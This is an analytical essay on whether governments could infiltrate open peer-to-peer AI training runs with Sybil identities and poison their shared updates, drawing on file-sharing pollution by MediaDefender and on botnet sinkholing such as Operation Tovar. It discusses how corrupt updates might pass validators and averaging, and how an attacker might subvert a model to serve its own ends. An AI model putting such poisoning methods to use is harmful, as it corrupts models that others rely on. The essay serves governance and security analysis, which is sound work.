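# Sybil infiltration and poisoning as state tools against peer-to-peer AI training

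## Training a model over the internet, and the idea of disrupting it from inside

Decentralised training builds an AI model on computers that belong to many different people and exchange their results over the ordinary internet. Most large models are trained in data centres, where one company owns the chips and an inspector knows where to go. A decentralised run has no single site to inspect, its participants can be in many countries, and some runs accept anyone with suitable hardware.

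A government could use that openness to interfere by joining. It could join under several *Sybil identities*, which are identities secretly controlled by the same party. It could then try *poisoning*, which means placing false content in a shared system so that its users get a bad result. The aim might be *sabotage*, which makes the model worse or stops its training, or *subversion*, which makes the model serve the attacker. How far any of this could work depends on how the members of a run combine their work.

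### One round of a shared run

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts the next word, and computes how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. The result is called the gradient, and the program uses it to adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In a data centre, thousands of chips do this on different text and pool their gradients after every step, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second.

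Home connections cannot carry that traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the delay for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that took about 235,000 steps to train. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sharing the gradients for one step would take about eight days, and the whole run 5,000 years.

The remedy is to share less often. In 2023 researchers published a method under the name DiLoCo, in which each participant, or *peer*, trains alone for many steps and then reports only the sum of its changes. Peers can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality. The largest open run so far, Covenant-72B, used a descendant of this method, and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe each round in enough detail to follow it through:

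1. All peers begin with the same copy of the model. Call its parameters θ.
2. Peer *r* trains its copy for 30 steps on its own share of the text and ends at slightly different parameters, θᵣ.
3. The peer subtracts one from the other: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. This difference is a "pseudo-gradient", thirty steps of learning summed into a single *update*.
4. The peer compresses the update and uploads it.
5. Every peer downloads the accepted updates, averages them and moves the shared model by the average: new θ = θ − α(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R)/R. Here R is the number of accepted updates and α is a step size, equal to 1 for most of the run.

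Then the next round starts from the new θ.

In step 4, a peer compresses its update by sending only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. For every 64 numbers in the update, it therefore sends an average of 14 bits instead of 2,048 (64 numbers of 32 bits each), which makes the update about 146 times smaller. The peer keeps what it left out and adds most of it to its next update. With this scheme, the peers computed for 20 minutes in each round and took about 70 seconds to exchange results.

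An intruder would care most about step 5. The rule that combines the updates is the *aggregation*, which in this run was a plain average. With twenty accepted updates and α at 1, each update moves the shared model by one twentieth of its own length. A peer with one of the twenty places therefore has little influence unless its update is far larger than the others. In Covenant-72B, a *validator*, a participant that scores updates and decides which ones count, first rejected the worst updates. The software then rescaled the rest to prevent any oversized update from dominating. An intruder who wants more influence needs more places, and so more identities.

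### Whole copies and slices of a model

Covenant-72B uses data parallelism, in which every peer holds the entire model and only the training text differs between peers. This keeps the mathematics simple, but even the smallest machine in the run must have room for the whole model.

In pipeline parallelism, the organisers split the model itself into slices. One group of peers holds the first few layers, the next group holds the next few, and so on. Text enters at one end, each stage passes its intermediate results to the next, and the corrections travel back the same way. Each peer needs memory for only one slice, so a gaming graphics card is enough, but the stages must constantly exchange data. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model, Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, puts a single transfer between stages at 67 megabytes, which takes about five seconds on a 100-megabit line. Pluralis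 Research, the company behind that system, redesigned the model to make each transfer a hundred times smaller, cutting the time to about a twentieth of a second.

In a data-parallel run, an intruder submits one of many updates to the whole model. In a pipeline, an intruder affects other peers' work more directly, because the output of its slice goes straight into the next peer's layers. The pipeline also changes who has a complete model at the end. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the later Pluralis system, in which no contributor ever holds all the parameters and services hosted by Pluralis save the *checkpoints*, the copies from which training can restart.

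### Who may join

Anyone may join a *permissionless* training run, while only participants picked by the organisers may join a *whitelisted* one. Two of the best-known earlier efforts, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and the Psyche network's Consilience model, were whitelisted. Lidin and colleagues present Covenant-72B as the first permissionless run at its scale. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors of computing power in its own token.

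Some open runs are harder to join than others, though. Covenant-72B expected each peer to bring eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which rent for about $50 an hour together. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, an account of a rival project, writes that on those terms "almost no one can join". The complaint is fair for hobbyists, but the requirement would not stop an intelligence agency. The Pluralis runs require much less hardware but use a program called the Authorizer to control entry. It checks the software of each arriving machine, assigns the machine to a slice and limits how fast newcomers enter.

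An agency could still infiltrate a whitelisted training run, but it would have to recruit or deceive a member whom the organisers already trust, which is a more familiar kind of job. The case for joining in bulk under invented names applies to permissionless runs, so the discussion below is about those.

### How large the runs are

The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training is a better measure of a run's size than the model's parameter count, because a developer can start training an enormous model and stop after two days. The usual estimate of FLOP is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The table applies this estimate to seven runs.

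| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP, roughly | Design | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Data parallel | Whitelisted |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Data parallel | Whitelisted |
| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis) | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | Pipeline | Open |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Data parallel | Open |
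| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Pipeline | Open |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | Pipeline | Developer's own rented machines |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | Pipeline | Open |

Covenant-72B leads by a good margin. At least 70 peers contributed to its training, though no more than 20 in any one round. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. Clark put the number of chips used at perhaps 160 at a time, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model.

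The Pluralis runs had more participants but trained smaller models. Node0-7.5B, the company's first open run, lasted a little over three weeks and drew more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards and 303 active participants, many of them on connections slower than 100 megabits a second. Its successor, Pluralis-8B, ran for 40 days on 330 contributor nodes, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Despite this turnover, it reached 63% of the efficiency of a data-centre baseline.

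Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but received the least training, about one seven-hundredth as much as Covenant-72B. Its developer stopped the run after two days to save money and describes it as a test of the system. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a developer trained a 176-billion-parameter model over the internet, but this was also a demonstration and used only four machines.

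In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier training had grown about fivefold. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI did not expect that to happen this decade, mainly because someone would have to pay for and supply the chips, though bandwidth looked solvable. Judging by the Folding@home volunteer project at its peak and the hardware behind Bitcoin, it thought the networks might grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. The top of that range depends on AI training attracting the kind of investment that cryptocurrency mining did.

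So far 2026 has fallen short of the trend. Twentyfold growth from the level of late 2025 would put a run at about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year, but no run in the table after March comes within a factor of ten of even Covenant-72B. After the company behind Covenant-72B left its part of the Bittensor network, another group took it over and renamed it. In April BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan for a trillion-parameter run there, but the model the group released in August had 8.6 billion parameters. A few slow months do not refute a five-year trend, but they are a reason not to assume it will continue.

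Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that the August model was built without averaging any updates. Contestants downloaded the current best model, improved it in private by whatever means they liked, and submitted the whole thing. A challenger replaced the champion only if it predicted text measurably better, and 203 of 2,163 challengers did. An intruder therefore has no average to corrupt, and can get something bad into the model only by submitting a version that beats the champion. This makes plain sabotage hard but leaves subversion possible.

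### Why a government might want a way in

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of training a model across many machines. In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates machines in many places. In *decentralised* training, a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates them. The techniques overlap heavily, but they pose largely different problems for a government, and these problems are often confused.

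The worry about decentralised training concerns what Kryś and colleagues call "shutdownability". Some proposals for governing AI assume that the authorities could halt the training or use of a model that proved dangerous. They could stop a data centre by finding the building and cutting the power, but they have no comparable way to stop a true peer-to-peer network. If one machine fails, the others reorganise, carry on and admit a replacement.

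Kryś and colleagues add that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, and the runs of 2026 support this. Covenant-72B's peers exchanged updates through storage provided by a single American company, Cloudflare. Pluralis runs its own gatekeeper and keeps its own checkpoints. A government that wanted to stop either run could have started by writing to one company. Infiltration becomes attractive when the company is abroad and won't cooperate, or when there is no longer a company to write to. Something slightly like the second case happened in Covenant-72B's part of Bittensor, where the founding company left and the network continued with a different project.

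The worry about distributed training is that developers could use it to evade regulation. Several laws and proposals apply to models above a certain amount of training computation, and they work only if regulators can find the computers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled a developer who spreads a training run over many small sites, each below the size at which the strictest proposal would require owners to register. Rahman estimates that $1.6 million of hardware would be enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in a proposed international agreement. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, where the European Union's AI Act adds duties, would take about $31 million, and reaching the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 would take $3.8 billion. The higher figures are extrapolations, because Rahman fitted the main efficiency terms to experiments with at most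 16 copies of a model, and the largest scenario has thousands.

Results like these are a poor argument for infiltration. Rahman's evader is a single well-funded developer working in secret, who has no reason to let strangers join the training run. Rahman's highest-rated remedies are chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers, limits on unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work. An agency might well plant an employee in such a firm, but it could not flood the run with Sybil identities, because the run is not open to the public.

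That leaves the open networks, where the present danger looks modest. Covenant-72B used less than half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the strictest of these proposals would forbid, and a twentieth of the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues concede that government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences keep pace. The case for being able to infiltrate these networks therefore rests mainly on forecasts. However, an open network can start from a strong model that someone else has published and train it further, and this later stage suits slow connections better than the first. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 this way, training an existing 32-billion-parameter model further with the help of more than 800 machines. Kryś and colleagues cite later benchmark tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the original model, though they could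 not tell whether the decentralised method was the cause.

But many people want these networks to succeed, for reasons a democratic government would have trouble dismissing. Pluralis wants models that are "owned by the collective". Kryś and colleagues list protection against the concentration of power, and access to private data that owners would never give a large company but might let a model learn from on their own machines. Clark thinks distributed training could shift the frontier from a few large firms to a wider federation. An agency that poisoned an open training run would damage a project whose members are mostly doing something legal and may include citizens of the agency's own country.

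### Denial, and the six premises

Infiltration would try to achieve what strategists call *denial*. Around 1960 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, writing about nuclear weapons and conventional defence, distinguished denial from punishment as ways of deterring an opponent. Punishment threatens to make opponents suffer after they act, for example by retaliating against a city. Denial, such as a well-defended border, deters opponents because they expect to fail, or expect that success will take more than it is worth.

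Punishment is poorly suited to open training because participants may be anonymous, they live under different laws, and each contributes a small part of the result. Denial doesn't require identifying anyone, because the government achieves its aim if the model turns out useless or arrives so late that nobody wants it.

A covert operation can spoil one training run, but it cannot discourage the next unless the organisers learn, or at least suspect, that someone sabotaged the first. A government that wants to deter them therefore has to leave some sign of the sabotage, and the organisers can then start looking for its machines.

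Some evidence suggests that open runs are fragile. The project that later produced Orion-100B first opened to the public in June 2025, planning to train a model with 15 billion parameters, and Cruz writes that the system "fell over almost immediately". Cruz blames both overload and adversarial attacks but does not say how much each contributed. The attackers' motives are also unknown, and on a network that pays for contributions they may only have wanted to be paid for work they had not done. The episode shows that a young system can collapse under hostile members, but it is weaker evidence about mature systems. In tests on a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of peers took part successfully in the averaging, and that it recovered fully once the system dropped the failing machines. But those machines were faulty, and a machine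 that fails openly is much easier to drop than one that sends false results.

The idea of disrupting a run from inside is an assembly of parts. Researchers on AI governance supply the worry, and researchers on machine-learning security supply the attacks. The precedents come from file-sharing networks, botnets and the Tor network, while a separate group of strategists has argued for sabotaging rival states' AI projects. Put together as an argument for a policy, the parts need six premises:

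1. Entry is open. A government's machines can get into the run and stay there without an approval that the organisers would refuse.
2. Identities are affordable. The government can hold enough places to matter, at a price it would accept, without the others noticing that the places have one owner.
3. Corrupt updates do harm. What the false members send gets past the validator and the aggregation and changes the shared model for the worse.
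4. The harm lasts. The organisers cannot undo it by expelling a few members and going back to last week's checkpoint.
5. The act is lawful, both under the government's own law and under the international rules that protect other states and their residents.
6. The response is tolerable. Whatever the members, their governments and other rivals do once they find out costs less than the run would have.

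The policy depends on all six premises. If each is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is about 12%. How strong the premises must be depends on the government's aim. A government that wants only a few weeks' delay can succeed with a weak version of the fourth. One that wants to plant a lasting behaviour in the finished model needs the third and fourth in their strongest form, and the members must never find out.

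## How MediaDefender and others poisoned file-sharing networks

Record labels and film studios tried something very like infiltration against the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, and for similar reasons. Napster, the first big song-swapping service, kept its list of who had which song on central computers in the United States, and American courts effectively shut it down in 2001. KaZaA, the most popular service after it, spread that list over tens of thousands of its users' machines, and the company behind it was hard to tie to any one country. The industry also sued individual users, which by some estimates cut illicit sharing by a fifth. In *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues describe a third approach, which had received little press at the time: labels and studios paid specialist firms to fill the networks with junk.

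The largest of these firms was MediaDefender, based in Santa Monica, California. Anderson (2007), in *Peer-to-peer poisoners*, interviewed one of its executives and reported that it had 60 staff and about 2,000 servers around the world. Audioholics' *MPAA RIAA Mercenaries Have Shady Activities Exposed* (2007) put the firm's internet connection at 9 gigabits a second. Its clients included every major record label and most film studios, though not Disney. They paid between $5,000 and $15,000 for each title MediaDefender protected.

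Most albums and films earn the bulk of their money in the first few months, so MediaDefender promised only to make a title hard to get for a month or two. The executive told Anderson that the company would never put an end to file-swapping. Clients often ran their own test downloads to see whether they were getting what they had paid for, and they kept paying.

### Four ways to spoil a download

Someone who wants a song searches for it, picks a result, connects to a user who has the file and receives the data. MediaDefender had a way to disrupt each step.

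MediaDefender used "spoofing", in which its software answered other people's searches with false results that led to places where no file existed. Most users looked only at the top five results, and the company hoped that a few failed downloads would make them give up.

"Decoying" caught users when they chose a file. MediaDefender offered fake files that were usually empty or held a trailer, and it copied the file sizes, naming habits and tags of real pirate groups. It had so much bandwidth that it could easily get the fakes into the top ten search results. Decoying was expensive because MediaDefender had to send a large, useless file to everyone it fooled.

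"Interdiction" targeted the people who had a real copy of a file. MediaDefender's servers connected to them constantly and used up their upload capacity, so that nobody else could fetch the file. The company used this method mostly in the first days after a leak or release.

The last method, "swarming", worked during the transfer, on networks where a user downloads pieces of one file from many people at once. MediaDefender offered to supply some of the pieces and then sent static, or nothing. Of the four methods, this one most resembles poisoning a training run, because the intruder accepts a share of a joint task and returns junk.

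### How much of KaZaA was fake

To measure the damage, Liang and colleagues built a program that posed as ordinary KaZaA users. It ran on ten computers and connected to nearly all of the 20,000 to 30,000 user machines that held parts of the index. On 1 May 2004 it searched them for seven current hits and recorded every copy on offer over 24 hours. The researchers then tested the most common versions automatically, counting a version as polluted if it would not play or its length differed from the CD's by more than 10%. For two of the songs, they also listened to every version that had passed and found that 7% to 8% were polluted.

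Between 19% and 77% of the copies were polluted, depending on the song. The most polluted song was also the most widely shared, with 1.8 million copies. Three of five older hits had less than 2% polluted copies, so careless copying by users cannot explain the figures for the new songs. The level of pollution held fairly steady over 19 days, partly because users downloaded fakes, left them unchecked in their shared folders and so passed them on.

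A user needs only one good copy. If 77% of copies are bad, a user picking at random needs a little over four tries on average to find a good one, and has about a 27% chance of failing five times in a row. At 95% bad, the average rises to twenty tries and the chance of five straight failures rises to about 77%. Pollution therefore had to reach very high levels to do more than delay a patient user.

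A method that took fewer resources soon came close to those levels. In *The Index Poisoning Attack in P2P File Sharing Systems*, Liang, Naoumov and Ross describe firms that put fake entries in the index without supplying fake files. Each entry carried a random identifier that matched no file. A user who clicked on one saw the word "looking" while the software kept searching. One machine could place thousands of these entries for a song without uploading any music.

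Researchers measured ten chart songs for an hour in April 2005 on FastTrack, the network underneath KaZaA, and ten others in June on Overnet, a differently built network. They treated anyone who advertised an implausible number of versions of the same song as a poisoner. A version that only poisoners offered probably did not exist, while one that ordinary users also had was probably a polluted file that had spread. They checked this rule by trying to download some 45,000 versions from FastTrack, and it was right more than 96% of the time.

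On FastTrack, 65% to 95% of the copies were fake for eight of the ten songs. The poisoners were less than 7% of the apparent users but supplied 77% of the copies. They were also Sybil identities, since 8,683 of these "users" came from 624 internet addresses, about fourteen per address. On Overnet, 27 poisoners advertised more copies than 12,545 ordinary users combined, though these figures are rough because the researchers saw only part of the traffic.

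Some of Overnet's poisoners also joined the index itself. The network made particular machines responsible for particular search words, and the poisoners placed their own machines where searches for the targeted songs would arrive. This let them do with a few machines what would otherwise have taken many. Those machines answered every query with a new batch of false results, and they also spoiled searches for any other title that shared a word with the target.

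### Why BitTorrent held up better

BitTorrent, which became the most popular file-sharing system, checks data as it arrives. *The Arms Race in P2P* (Bauer, Grunwald and Sicker, 2009) explains how. Whoever first shares a file cuts it into pieces and computes a *hash* of each one, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the piece changes. The hashes go into a small description file, the torrent, which every downloader fetches first. When a piece arrives, the downloader's software computes its hash and compares it with the one in the torrent. If they differ, the software discards the piece and requests another copy.

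Because of this check, swarming could waste a downloader's time but could not corrupt the file. MediaDefender conceded this after readers of Anderson's article objected that its claims about BitTorrent were impossible. The company said it was trying to slow transfers down and considered a slow enough transfer a win. Anderson thought this "a hollow victory", since the downloader still gets the right file.

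In *Candidate Talk*, Dhungel and Li summarise measurements of live attacks and of attacks staged on private test networks, and call the attacks on downloaders "largely unsuccessful". They thought attacks on the first person to share a file were more promising, if the attacker found the file quickly enough. In *Stealing Bandwidth from BitTorrent Seeders*, Adamsky, Khayam and colleagues (2014) take a less favourable view of Dhungel's work on attacking sharers. They cite a result of hers in which hogging a sharer's upload capacity lengthened downloads by 10% at most, and read another of her papers as concluding that attacks on the first sharer fail.

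Later attacks were much more effective than those in the earlier research. Adamsky and colleagues exploited a flaw in a BitTorrent extension and report that three malicious peers could slow everyone else by up to 415%, presumably making downloads take about five times as long. They also proposed a fix. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2013), in *Preventing Piracy Content Propagation in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, combined false index entries, wasted connections and false data, and made downloads on real networks take at least three times as long. Even so, a user could still get a film the same evening if it took three hours to download instead of one.

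An attack in 2015 came closer to stopping downloads altogether. Ernesto (2015), in *Popular Torrents Being Sabotaged by IPv6 Peer Flood*, reported that unknown attackers were flooding popular downloads with fake peers, and that a weakness in the widely used uTorrent program made some files nearly impossible to get. Both this attack and Adamsky's left the hash check intact and exploited repairable flaws in how the software found peers or shared out its connections.

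The hash check, however, shows only that a piece matches the torrent, not that the torrent's content matches its title. A poisoner who publishes a torrent of a fake film supplies correct hashes for it. Someone has to look at the content to catch the fake, and sites that employed moderators to do so were much harder to fool. TorrentFreak's *MediaDefender Founders Leave Sinking Ship*, an account by a news site sympathetic to file-sharers, notes that the company's fakes worked best where there was little or no moderation.

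Relying on users to identify fake files worked badly. KaZaA let people rate files, but only 0.8% to 1.8% of the copies in the 2004 measurements had a rating. For the most polluted song, about half of the copies with a good rating were fakes. Liang and colleagues concluded that the pollution firms were rating their own files. This is probably right, though the pattern varied between songs. For another song, more than half of all copies were polluted, but only 2% of the well-rated ones were. Forums that published lists of verified hashes gave better guidance, but they were centralised, and legal pressure forced a popular one to close.

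Users also tried to shut the poisoners out. *The P2P war* describes community lists of suspect internet addresses, which add-on programs for the main file-sharing clients used to block connections automatically. *TorrentGuard* (2011) found that internet addresses could identify the publishers of fake BitTorrent files, but usernames could not. In the FastTrack data, Liang, Naoumov and Ross calculated that blocking 53 small ranges of addresses would have removed all 624 addresses they had linked to poisoners and left more than 62,000 other ranges unblocked. This test favoured the blocking rule, which looked for the same behaviour they had used to define a poisoner. They admitted that a poisoner could escape by spreading its machines over a great many ranges, but thought the cost would be exorbitant. It may have been for a firm that charged $15,000 a title, but a government has more money to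 spend.

Automatic bans can also hit honest peers. A BitTorrent piece usually has sixteen blocks, which may come from different peers, and one false block makes the whole piece fail its check. Zhang and colleagues explain that uTorrent then counted a strike against every peer that had contributed, so an honest peer that uploaded a lot was especially likely to be banned. A rival program, Vuze, avoided this by keeping the bad piece until it had a good one and comparing the two block by block.

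### The leaked emails and the Revision3 outage

A leak hurt MediaDefender more than these defences did. In September 2007 a group calling itself MediaDefender-Defenders released about 700 megabytes of the company's internal email, which a teenage hacker had obtained after an employee forwarded his work messages to a private Gmail account. The company's opponents learned from the emails what to look for. Digital Media Law Project's *MediaDefender v. isoHunt.com and GPiO.org* (2008) lists among the reported contents the company's strategies, the torrents it was watching and the effectiveness of its fakes.

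The emails also added detail about MiiVi, a video download site that MediaDefender had secretly set up and that a TorrentFreak blogger had already traced to the company. Audioholics, in an openly hostile article, claims that the site tricked visitors into installing software that searched their computers for pirated files, and that the film industry's trade association had asked for it. Neither claim is well established. MediaDefender took the site down after it was exposed and, according to Audioholics, tried again under another name.

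Neowin's *Leaked Media Defender e-mails reveal secrets* relays a report that MediaDefender had been working with the New York Attorney General's office on a secret law-enforcement project. According to Audioholics, the office wanted data on what identifiable people were doing online. The Audioholics article objects that this would let a prosecutor buy evidence the Constitution might not let him collect himself. The project became public because a MediaDefender employee was careless with his email.

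MediaDefender sent legal demands to sites that posted the leaked messages. Several replied that American courts had no jurisdiction over them, and the messages stayed up. The leak cost MediaDefender's parent company, ArtistDirect, nearly a million dollars. ArtistDirect had paid $43 million for MediaDefender in 2005, but TorrentFreak later found that its shares were trading at two cents and both founders had left.

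The second incident hurt a bystander, Revision3, an internet television company in San Francisco that lawfully used BitTorrent to distribute its own shows. It ran a tracker, a server that helps downloaders find one another, and for some time had left it open to other people's files. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antipiracy fight knocks out Diggnation and other Revision3 Web shows* (2008), pirates were using the tracker, and MediaDefender had been planting false information on it for months without telling Revision3.

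In May 2008 Revision3 noticed the copyrighted material and restricted the tracker to approved computers. MediaDefender's machines were locked out but kept trying to reconnect. Their requests overwhelmed Revision3's network from Saturday until the middle of Tuesday and took down its website and staff email. Revision3's chief executive, Jim Louderback, said about 90% of the requests came from MediaDefender. He told SC Magazine, in *Web TV network blames anti-P2P firm for DoS attack*, that they had arrived at more than 7,000 packets a second and that the outage had cost tens of thousands of dollars. He also said the FBI was investigating.

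Both companies called the incident an accident, and MediaDefender's chief executive suggested that Revision3 might have made a technical mistake of its own. I see no reason to doubt that it was an accident, so it is a useful warning that poisoning a network can cause harm nobody intended.

MediaDefender's machines attacked the television company by accident, after the company sensibly switched from open entry to a list of approved members. The organisers of a training run could make the same change at any moment and trigger a similar attack. Louderback asked the Los Angeles Times, "What if these computers had been at a hospital?" MediaDefender had no special legal protection, since a 2002 bill to legalise such attacks by copyright owners had failed in Congress.

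### Files and updates

The file-sharing cases are good evidence that an outsider can join an open network under many identities, at modest cost, and stay for years. They are much weaker evidence that an outsider could ruin a training run, because model updates differ from files in some ways that help the attacker and others that help the defender.

The poisoner's main advantage is that an update has no correct hash. A song is finished before anyone shares it, so the first sharer can compute the hashes once, and every downloader can then check a piece in a fraction of a second without trusting the sender. Nobody knows what an update should contain until a peer has done the training, and two honest peers that train on different text will send different but correct updates. A slightly harmful update may look much like an honest one from a peer with poor text or a faulty machine.

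On BitTorrent, false data never reached the finished file, so MediaDefender's swarming could at most delay a download. In a training run, false data that gets past the checks becomes part of the model, so an attacker could conceivably subvert the model.

Defenders of a training run have an advantage over KaZaA users because they work together. A KaZaA user chose one copy alone and got either the song or a fake. A training run collects many updates and can score them before using any, as Covenant-72B's validator did, and averaging dilutes the bad updates that get through. The organisers can also return to an earlier checkpoint if they notice the damage.

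Scoring also makes it less effective to flood the network with false users, the attack that worked best on FastTrack. FastTrack's index accepted every entry, so 8,683 false users could bury the real ones. In Covenant-72B, thousands of false peers would have gained nothing unless their updates scored well enough to win some of the twenty places in a round. Each peer would also have needed expensive hardware, whereas fourteen false KaZaA users could share one internet address.

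Merely wasting the network's time also looks unpromising. A Covenant-72B round took about 21 minutes and used roughly $350 of computing, at $50 an hour for each of twenty peers. To delay the run by one day, an attacker would have had to spoil 68 rounds, and the organisers would have had that whole day to identify the members responsible.

Pipeline runs are more exposed because each machine passes its results straight to the next, as in a BitTorrent swarm, but without a hash to check them against. The Overnet poisoners who placed their own machines in the path of other people's searches are a closer precedent than the crowds on FastTrack. These poisoners needed very few machines, and they also harmed users who weren't looking for the targeted songs.

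Delaying a training run is also worth less to a government than delaying pirates was to a record label. A label could recover a $15,000 fee by frustrating pirates for a month, because that month included the weeks when an album sold best. A model stays useful for longer than a single stays in the charts, and its builders can usually extend the training run. A government that paid for a month's delay on MediaDefender's terms would need some reason to think that particular month mattered.

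## How governments have infiltrated botnets and the Tor network

MediaDefender worked for private clients and without special legal protection. Police forces have since used similar methods against criminals, usually with a judge's permission, and in one case a military command reportedly took part. They have usually targeted *botnets*, which are groups of computers that criminals have infected with malware, usually without the owners' knowledge, and control remotely, often to send spam or steal passwords.

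Early botnets took orders from a few central servers, so police could stop a botnet by seizing its servers. Some criminals then stopped using central servers, much as file-sharers had after Napster. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine, or *bot*, keeps a list of other bots' addresses and exchanges orders and software with them.

### How false addresses isolate a botnet

*SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) compared the peer-to-peer botnets then known and identified two weaknesses they all shared. Bots have to cooperate to spread orders, and they cannot verify each other's identity, because that would require a central authority, which the design exists to avoid. An outsider who works out the botnet's protocol can therefore join by posing as an infected machine.

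Infected computers join and leave the network, so bots regularly request new addresses from their neighbours. The infiltrator replies with the addresses of its own machines, known as *sinkholes*. It must also remove the real addresses from the bots' lists and block any backup channel the criminals have built in. If all this works, the only machines each bot can reach are sinkholes. The bots keep running and requesting orders, but their owner can no longer reply.

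An infiltrator still can't issue commands. All the botnets active at the time signed their commands with a cryptographic key that only the operator held, and bots ignored anything unsigned. This kept out false content, roughly as the hash check did for BitTorrent, so attackers targeted the connections instead. A training run could also require signed updates, but a signature proves only who sent an update, not that the sender did the training honestly.

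Joining a network also reveals far more of its computers than scanning it from outside. Most home computers are behind a router that blocks incoming connections, so a scanner cannot reach them, but they will contact a peer whose address they have. In November 2012 Rossow and colleagues scanned one Sality botnet for a day and found 22,351 internet addresses. A machine they had placed inside the network three weeks earlier was contacted by 912,090.

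The researchers then tested takeover methods on the four botnet families still active. Kelihos was easy to take over, since an infiltrator could replace a bot's whole list of peers at once. ZeroAccess was also vulnerable, though its lists changed so fast that an attacker would have to keep flooding it with false entries. Zeus blocked any address that sent too many requests, and its bots had other ways to find each other if they were cut off.

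Sality's defence is the most relevant to a training run. Each bot scored its neighbours, raised the score of those that answered correctly, and recommended only high scorers to others. The researchers' machines got in by following the rules exactly and earning good scores, but the scoring stopped them from displacing other well-scored machines from the lists kept by bots behind home routers.

A botnet's survival was poor evidence that it could withstand attack. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived families even though it was fairly simple to sinkhole. Similarly, open training runs may have survived so far because no capable opponent has tried to stop them.

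### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, appeared in September 2011 and stole banking passwords. *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* (2014) set out the FBI's case against it and put American losses above $100 million. Security researchers estimated that it had infected 500,000 to a million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and that roughly 250,000 were active at any time. The FBI identified one of its leaders as Evgeniy Bogachev, who lived in Russia, out of reach of American police.

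Earlier attempts to poison the network had failed. Krebs on Security (2014) interviewed two unnamed experts who helped run the successful operation. One admitted that the first attack had missed a whole layer of the botnet, a set of infected machines that relayed messages between the bots and the criminals. The criminals studied each attack and fixed the weaknesses it had exploited. According to Peterson, they could update nearly the entire botnet within 24 hours. By 2014 the experts had been studying the botnet for two and a half years.

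The new attempt, Operation Tovar, had to cut three channels at once. Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), in *Gameover Zeus*, describe them:

- **The peer lists.** The team replaced genuine addresses with sinkholes.
- **The relays.** A bot moved to a new relay only if its current one stopped working, so the team needed internet providers to help force the switch.
- **The backup.** Each week the software generated 1,000 nonsense web addresses. A bot that had lost contact tried them in turn, and the criminals had to register only one to get it back.

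Researchers had worked out the formula for the web addresses and could predict each week's list, but they needed a court order to redirect or block them. On 28 May 2014 a federal judge in Pittsburgh granted a temporary order without notifying the defendants, under laws that let the government seek injunctions against fraud and illegal interception. The order required the American registries to redirect the generated addresses to a substitute server, and the largest American internet providers to block those ending in Russia's *.ru*. Officials could record which machines connected to the server but could not collect the content of their messages.

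The takeover began two days later. Authorities in more than ten other countries and many security companies helped, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The criminals did not fight back, which surprised one of Krebs's experts. He also said it was hard to tell when the takeover had succeeded, because nobody could see the whole network.

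Even the number of machines is uncertain. CrowdStrike, which took part in the operation, reported in *GameOver* (2014) isolating more than two million, at least twice the estimate Peterson had given the court, and called this a lower bound. It may have counted some machines more than once as their addresses changed. Rossow and colleagues had found 19% of Zeus bots at more than one address in a single day. CrowdStrike also had to allow for false identities that other researchers' monitoring tools had added to the network. An agency that infiltrated a training run might have similar trouble measuring its effect.

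The criminals also used the botnet to spread Cryptolocker, a program that locked people's files for ransom. The operation shut that down too, and Peterson told the court beforehand that anyone whose files were already locked would lose the chance to buy the key. Peterson expected this to affect few people, because the criminals gave victims only 72 hours to pay.

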